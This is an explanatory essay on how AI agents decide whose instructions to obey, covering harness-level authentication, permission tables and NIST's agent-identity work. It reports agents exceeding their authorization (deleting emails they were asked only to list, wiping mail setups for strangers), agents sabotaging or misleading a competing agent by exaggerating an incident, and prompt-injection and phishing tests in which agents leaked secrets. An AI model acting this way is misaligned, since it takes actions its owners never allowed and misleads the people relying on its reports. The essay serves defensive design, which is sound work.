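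A practical advantage of the rule is that a model doesn't need to establish who is writing if it would grant the request to any of its principals. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators who build on its models, and end users.

The costs of the two possible mistakes explain when this works. Let B be the harm from obeying a false request and G the harm from ignoring a genuine one. If p is the probability that the request is genuine, obeying does less expected harm than ignoring it when

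p > B / (B + G)

Suppose that wrongly withholding the phone numbers does 1 unit of harm, because singers have to ask each other for them, and wrongly sharing them does 19. The agent should then follow a request to stop sharing them if there is more than a 5% chance that the request is genuine, but follow a request to publish them only if that chance is above 95%.

Now suppose the agent also reads a temperature sensor in the choir's hall and emails the caretaker when the pipes are about to freeze. One night in January, an impostor writes in Marta's name that somebody has broken into the agent's mail account, and asks it to send nothing until further notice. If the agent obeys this cautious-sounding request, the caretaker gets no warning and the pipes may burst. Suppose obeying a fake message would do 90 units of harm and ignoring a genuine one would do 10. The agent should then comply only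 if it is more than 90% sure that Marta wrote the message.

The rule therefore fails if the agent judges caution by how a request sounds. The agent should instead consider the harm that would follow if the request were false, because stopping can do as much harm as acting. Gabriele's email also asked for a kind of caution by telling the agents to trust one account less. If Doug and Mira had required little proof for that reason, they would have stopped listening to their real owner. In the same study, a non-owner's wish to protect a secret led Ash to wipe its own mail setup, and Alex's objections about privacy led Ash to delete other researchers' details from its notes.

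An agent can often grant the low-risk part of such a request and refuse the rest. The choir's agent could stop sending out private information but keep warning the caretaker. Doug and Mira could have continued their routine work for Andy's Discord account but held back deletions and transfers until he confirmed them through a channel the supposed thief did not control.

Even a temporary hold gives a stranger some power over the agent. If an unverified message can delay deletions for an hour, somebody who sends one every hour can delay them indefinitely. Each request would be small and would seem to need little proof. The agent would have to consider the combined effect of the delays, or allow one hold and require proof for the next.

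## Setting authority outside the conversation

Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every false correction in the tests by Basta and colleagues, but never changed an account's email address without a valid code. This difference suggests that software should establish who is speaking, so that nobody can persuade the agent that they are someone else.

### Can text prove who sent it?

A short argument supports this approach.

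1. Instructions and data both reach a model as text.
2. Text alone does not prove who sent it.
3. Therefore, a model alone cannot reliably authenticate an instruction.

The model reads only text, but senders don't write all of it. The harness adds the role tags, and a well-built harness stops anyone from typing a working tag into a message. It can add the sender's account number with the same protection. Some of the text in the context window therefore has a known source, although role confusion may lead the model to treat it like the rest.

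Text can also prove its origin in one special case, when it includes a digital signature, which is a string of characters that a program computes from the message and a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Ordinary chat messages aren't signed, but if Marta's phone signed hers, the signatures would be enough to show that they came from her phone. Checking a signature requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which an ordinary program does far more reliably than a language model. The public key also has to come from somewhere other than the message.

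The conclusion therefore holds for a model that has only the conversation. It can often guess correctly who the sender is from a name or writing style, but an impostor can copy both. Quizzing the sender doesn't help unless the model has trusted answers to check the replies against.

The conclusion is much weaker when a model runs inside trusted software, because the software can authenticate the sender and the model only has to use the result. This works if the software identifies the account correctly and reports it where no sender can write, and if the model then acts on the report. The model is the least predictable part, as Ash's inconsistent use of account numbers showed. The software can remove that uncertainty by acting on the result in the model's place.

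### One request in a safer design

Suppose an account with the display name Marta tells the choir's agent to delete the folder of old recordings. A safer harness would first authenticate the account. It would ignore the display name and compare the account number reported by the chat service with the one Marta registered when she set up the agent.

The harness then looks up that account's permissions in a table that Marta can edit and the agent can't. The February agents, by contrast, could edit their workspace files.

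| Account | Read the calendar | Change the calendar | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | Yes | After she confirms |
| Owen and Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Anyone else | No | No | No |

The model receives only the tools that the table allows. An impostor using Marta's name would have an unknown account, so the model would get no tools. If Owen sent the request, the model could look up dates for him but could not delete the folder, however good his arguments were.

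If the request came from Marta's own account, the harness would pause before the deletion and require her confirmation, because she might have no other copy. It would send the question to an app on her phone instead of the chat. The harness would write the question itself, including the folder's name and the number of files, since a persuaded model might describe the deletion as tidying up. Her approval would cover that folder once and expire after a few minutes, because her reason for giving it might not apply later.

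A group chat complicates this design, because everything in the context window can influence the model. Suppose Owen writes a long argument for moving the rehearsal, and Marta then asks an unrelated question. If the harness gives the model Marta's tools, the model may use them to do what Owen wants. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy: it has authority that somebody else tricks it into using. A strict harness would allow only the actions that every sender in the context window may request:

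allowed = P(s₁) ∩ P(s₂) ∩ … ∩ P(sₙ)

Here P(s) is the set of actions that sender s may request. With Owen's messages in the window, Marta could not change the calendar and would have to start a private session. An email agent would lose all its tools after one message from a stranger. A compromise is to ask Marta whenever the model proposes an action that another sender in the window may not request, but she would then have to answer more questions.

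### What a persuaded model can still do

This design would have protected Ash's files from the person who posed as Chris. Ash might still have believed the impostor, but the harness would have blocked any deletion requested from that account. The design would have done less against the false emergency if the harness let non-owners ask Ash to send email, because the warning would have looked like any other message.

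A persuaded model can misuse any permission it has. The choir's agent could give the singers the wrong rehearsal time or leave an important message out of Marta's summary. If the harness checks which tools the model calls but not what it writes, the agent could also tell Owen something private it had looked up for Marta.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), a simulation study by an independent researcher, measured a similar gap. The agents in each pair handled one security incident each and competed for a slot that both needed to meet their deadlines. Nobody tried to persuade them, but the competition gave each a reason to set the other back. Some agents lowered the priority of the other's incident or removed it from the queue. The software permitted this, although it was outside their assignment.

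Kanchi tested two defences, a simple program that compared each action with the written assignments and a second model that judged each action before it ran. Both blocked every action that violated the assignments. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 episodes in 40 to at most one. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating how serious its own incident was. Neither defence detected this, because the agent was acting only on its assigned incident.

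The harness can also have faults. Suppose an impostor persuades the model in 30% of attempts, and the harness lets through 0.1% of forbidden actions at random. If the two failures are independent, about three attempts in 10,000 succeed. But software faults are rarely random. An attacker who knows that a setting matches users by display name, as some of OpenClaw's did, can get past the harness every time, so the success rate returns to 30%.

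### Shared, delegated and stolen accounts

An account number identifies an account, which several people may use. If the choir's committee shares one login, the harness can't distinguish Marta from Owen, and it will let both do everything the account may do. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns about a related habit: people sharing their passwords with agents, so that no one can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

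Delegation gives people a reason to share passwords. Marta might want Owen to run the calendar while she is on holiday. If she gives him her password, he can also delete files, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them did it. A better grant would name Owen, cover only calendar changes and end when she returns. If Owen then uses an agent of his own, that agent should have no more power than he does. Software can check this at each step:

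D₃ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₁

D₁ is what Marta may do, D₂ is what she lets Owen do, and D₃ is what Owen lets his agent do. NIST says developers are still working on standards for passing such limits along a chain of people and agents.

A thief who controls Marta's account passes the account check. Kirk and Daly tested this situation in *Phishing the agent* (2026) for Okta, which sells identity-management products. They assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account an owner used to control an OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the owner's computer, including its password store. The agent agreed that showing a secret access token in the chat would be risky, but the attacker still obtained the token.

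This was one demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says attackers need to work "long and slow", which suggests the models' caution at least delays them.

The agent in Okta's test obeyed the account it was supposed to obey, so a better account check would not have helped. Asking Marta to confirm on her phone would stop a thief who has only her chat account, but not one who also has the phone. Limiting what the agent can reach would protect her in both cases. As Kirk and Daly put it, "Agents can't expose secrets they were never given." In another of their tests, which involved no attacker, an agent running on a model without the usual safeguards was supposed to complete a web form but entered all its stored passwords and keys in the email field.

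Time limits also reduce the damage. NIST points out that many access tokens work for whoever presents them. A stolen one therefore works until it expires or the owner cancels it. A token stolen at a random point in its life has half its lifetime left on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day token and five minutes for a ten-minute token.

### Knowing the owner and knowing what the owner wants

A harness can establish who is asking and what that person may request, but the agent still has to work out what the person requested. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives and deletes some of the emails. Emily owns the mailbox, and nobody has impersonated her. She could have ordered the deletions, but she asked only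 for suggestions.

The AuthorizationBench benchmark has 286 tasks. Of these, 44 come directly from documented cases and 242 are variations. Each task specifies the owner's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would exceed it. The researchers deliberately left those actions technically possible. A simulated owner answered questions but did not volunteer where the limits were.

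Zhang and colleagues ran 286 tasks with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. The rate was nearly the same (19.1%) among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authorization.

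Zhang and colleagues say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. This overstates the risk, because they built the tasks from known failures and put the agents under some kind of pressure. On these tasks, however, the measured rate of 19.2% could be too low, because the benchmark counts only the unauthorized actions that the researchers specified in advance.

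| Comparison | Exceeded authorization | Exceeded authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from the unauthorized action | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure | Malicious injection: 17.6% | Benign pressure: 23.5% |
| Agent asked the owner before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

The difference in harm across the 91 matched pairs of tasks could be due to chance. A safety test that measures only harmful outcomes would therefore miss many unauthorized actions, such as deleting Emily's unimportant emails.

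The comparison of pressures used 87 matched pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, planted text told the agent to exceed its authorization or misrepresented what the owner had allowed. In the other, the pressure came from an ordinary feature of the work. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, by about 6 percentage points (p = 0.002), possibly because developers train models to recognize planted commands, while ordinary tasks don't look like attacks. Stronger attacks might have reversed the result, and the comparison didn't measure how often agents would overstep without any pressure.

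Agents that asked the owner before finishing exceeded their authorization less often, with odds about 40% lower after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mainly when the limits were easier to notice. Testing whether asking itself helps would require randomly assigning which agents could ask.

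The simulated owner was also unusually helpful, since it was always available and was instructed to refuse any proposal that exceeded the authorization. A busy owner might approve without reading, which NIST compares with attacks that send people login requests until they approve one by reflex. In AuthorizationBench, agents asked a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. At that rate, an owner who delegated 50 tasks a day would be interrupted on about 16 of them. Asking also helps only if the agent asks the right person, which Ash didn't do before it wiped its mail setup.

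AuthorizationBench's results are easier to interpret if we separate the actions that the software permits from those that the owner has assigned. Kanchi defines a violation as an action that changes something and is permitted but not assigned. Narrowing the permissions to match the assignments would prevent every violation, but Kanchi argues that large organizations can't do this, because they assign work by the hour and change permissions slowly. Marta might manage it for an agent with five regular jobs. But if she wrote "sort out Thursday" without saying whether that included moving the rehearsal, no permission table could settle it.

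### Training models to respect rank

Training could help with the judgements that a permission table can't make. The usual method, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, is to give a model examples in which instructions of different ranks conflict and train it to follow the higher-ranking one. The paper also notes that the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's published description of the model, sets out a "chain of command" for instructions. Independent tests are better evidence of how a model behaves than a system card, which can state what the developer intends.

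*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, with five runs each. In some conflicts, the user asked for something that the system prompt prohibited. In others, the output of a tool, such as an email or a web page, contained an instruction that interfered with the user's task. The table shows how often selected models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

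| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

These differences are large, and the best scores show that models can follow the hierarchy very well in tests of this kind. But results vary by test, since a version of Qwen3-235B was among the models most obedient to the system prompt in the experiment by Menon and colleagues.

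Both models from the February study are in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 never followed an instruction planted in a tool's output, yet Doug and Mira, two agents that ran on it, gave files to strangers. These results are consistent because *IH-Benchmark* tests how models treat instructions from different roles and has only one user. It doesn't test whether a model distinguishes an owner from a stranger when both write as users.

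Some of the rules that models broke most often are easy for a harness to enforce. When the system prompt prohibited all tool calls, the models obeyed only 53.2% of the time on average. A harness could guarantee obedience by offering no tools.

Explicit warnings helped some models. A detailed warning about untrusted tool output raised Grok's score on those conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, but left Qwen's at about 5%. McCauley and colleagues used attacks written in advance, so these scores may be lower against an attacker who adapts to each refusal.

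Experiments by Kariyappa and Suh support that concern. They had models check for conflicts between instructions, either while starting to answer or after drafting a reply. The best version reduced GPT-5.3's failures by 86% against fixed attacks but by only 45% against adaptive ones. Kariyappa and Suh also found that models fail at different stages. A model may overlook the higher-ranking instruction, notice both instructions but choose the wrong one, or choose correctly in its reasoning and then break the rule in its answer. In an example of the third kind, a model noted that it must not reveal a protected code, then included the code in its reply. More training on which role outranks which would do little to prevent that kind of failure.

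*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a method that changes the model's calculations as it runs, strengthening the effect of the higher-ranking text and weakening the effect of text that conflicts with it. This raised obedience to the system prompt from below 18% to as much as 92% in open models. But software outside the model still has to label correctly which text has priority. With the labels reversed in the test with the chief executive and the intern, Qwen2.5-7B followed the chief executive 7.8% of the time instead of 34.2%.

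### What training and enforcement each leave exposed

The best argument for training is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. A well-trained agent might recognize that "suggest which emails to delete" is not an order to delete them, or that exaggerating an incident harms a colleague. It can also use this judgement in a harness whose designer never thought of the problem.

Kanchi's results suggest that newer models behave better in some of these cases. In one test, earlier-generation models interfered with another agent's work in nine episodes out of ten, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 100 episodes. But the newer models' stated reasons for refusing mostly concerned harm to the other agent rather than the limits of their own assignment. That reasoning might not stop them from deleting Emily's unimportant emails.

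Trained models still fail some of the time, which a persistent attacker can exploit. The highest overall score on *IH-Benchmark* was 97.8%. If that meant each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 31 attempts. Training also can't give a model evidence about the sender of a particular message, which has to come from the harness.

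External enforcement still applies even if somebody has persuaded the model. If Owen's account can't delete files, he gains nothing by asking 31 times. Marta can also read the permission table and know what it allows, which she can't do with a model's weights. But enforcement covers only what somebody thought to restrict. It leaves Marta exposed to misuse of permitted actions, a stolen account, and rules she set too broadly or forgot to update. Strict rules also make the agent less useful, so she may loosen them.

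Leaving an action out of the list an agent is shown may make the agent less likely to take it, even if the action is still possible. Kanchi varied whether the agents' list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent. When it did, in conditions that combined competition with a stated payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When the list left interference out, none of the three models interfered in any of 624 episodes, although the tool was still available. GLM-5 often returned empty replies in some of these conditions, so its zeros are weaker evidence. A harness should still block forbidden actions, because an attacker could mention an action that the list leaves out.

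Marta would do best to put identity and irreversible actions under external control, and let the model decide what no rule can specify. The harness then has to get a few facts right that software can check, and Marta can correct most of the model's mistakes.

### NIST's work on agent identity

No widely accepted standard yet specifies how to build such a system for agents. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative's priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security, according to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The guidelines are expected to be voluntary, according to the same article, so its claim that the launch turns agent risk into a "regulatory compliance obligation" is premature.

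The work on identity comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In February, the center asked for comments on NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a demonstration project. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the center received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles that draw on them.

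The principles resemble the design for the choir's agent. Each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people take part in higher-stakes decisions. The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

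NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The center still has to run its demonstrations and publish a practice guide with example systems. Meanwhile, NIST recommends building on existing protocols such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password.

A separate NIST document covers agents that bypass their operators' controls without being told to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and evaluation. This problem differs from a stranger talking an agent into obeying, but both require a way to stop the agent from outside.

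Work on agent identity is further along for companies than for people like Marta. A company can register its agents and issue their credentials centrally. NIST says that in consumer settings a business may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it uses, and work on credentials tying an agent to a particular person is still at an early stage.
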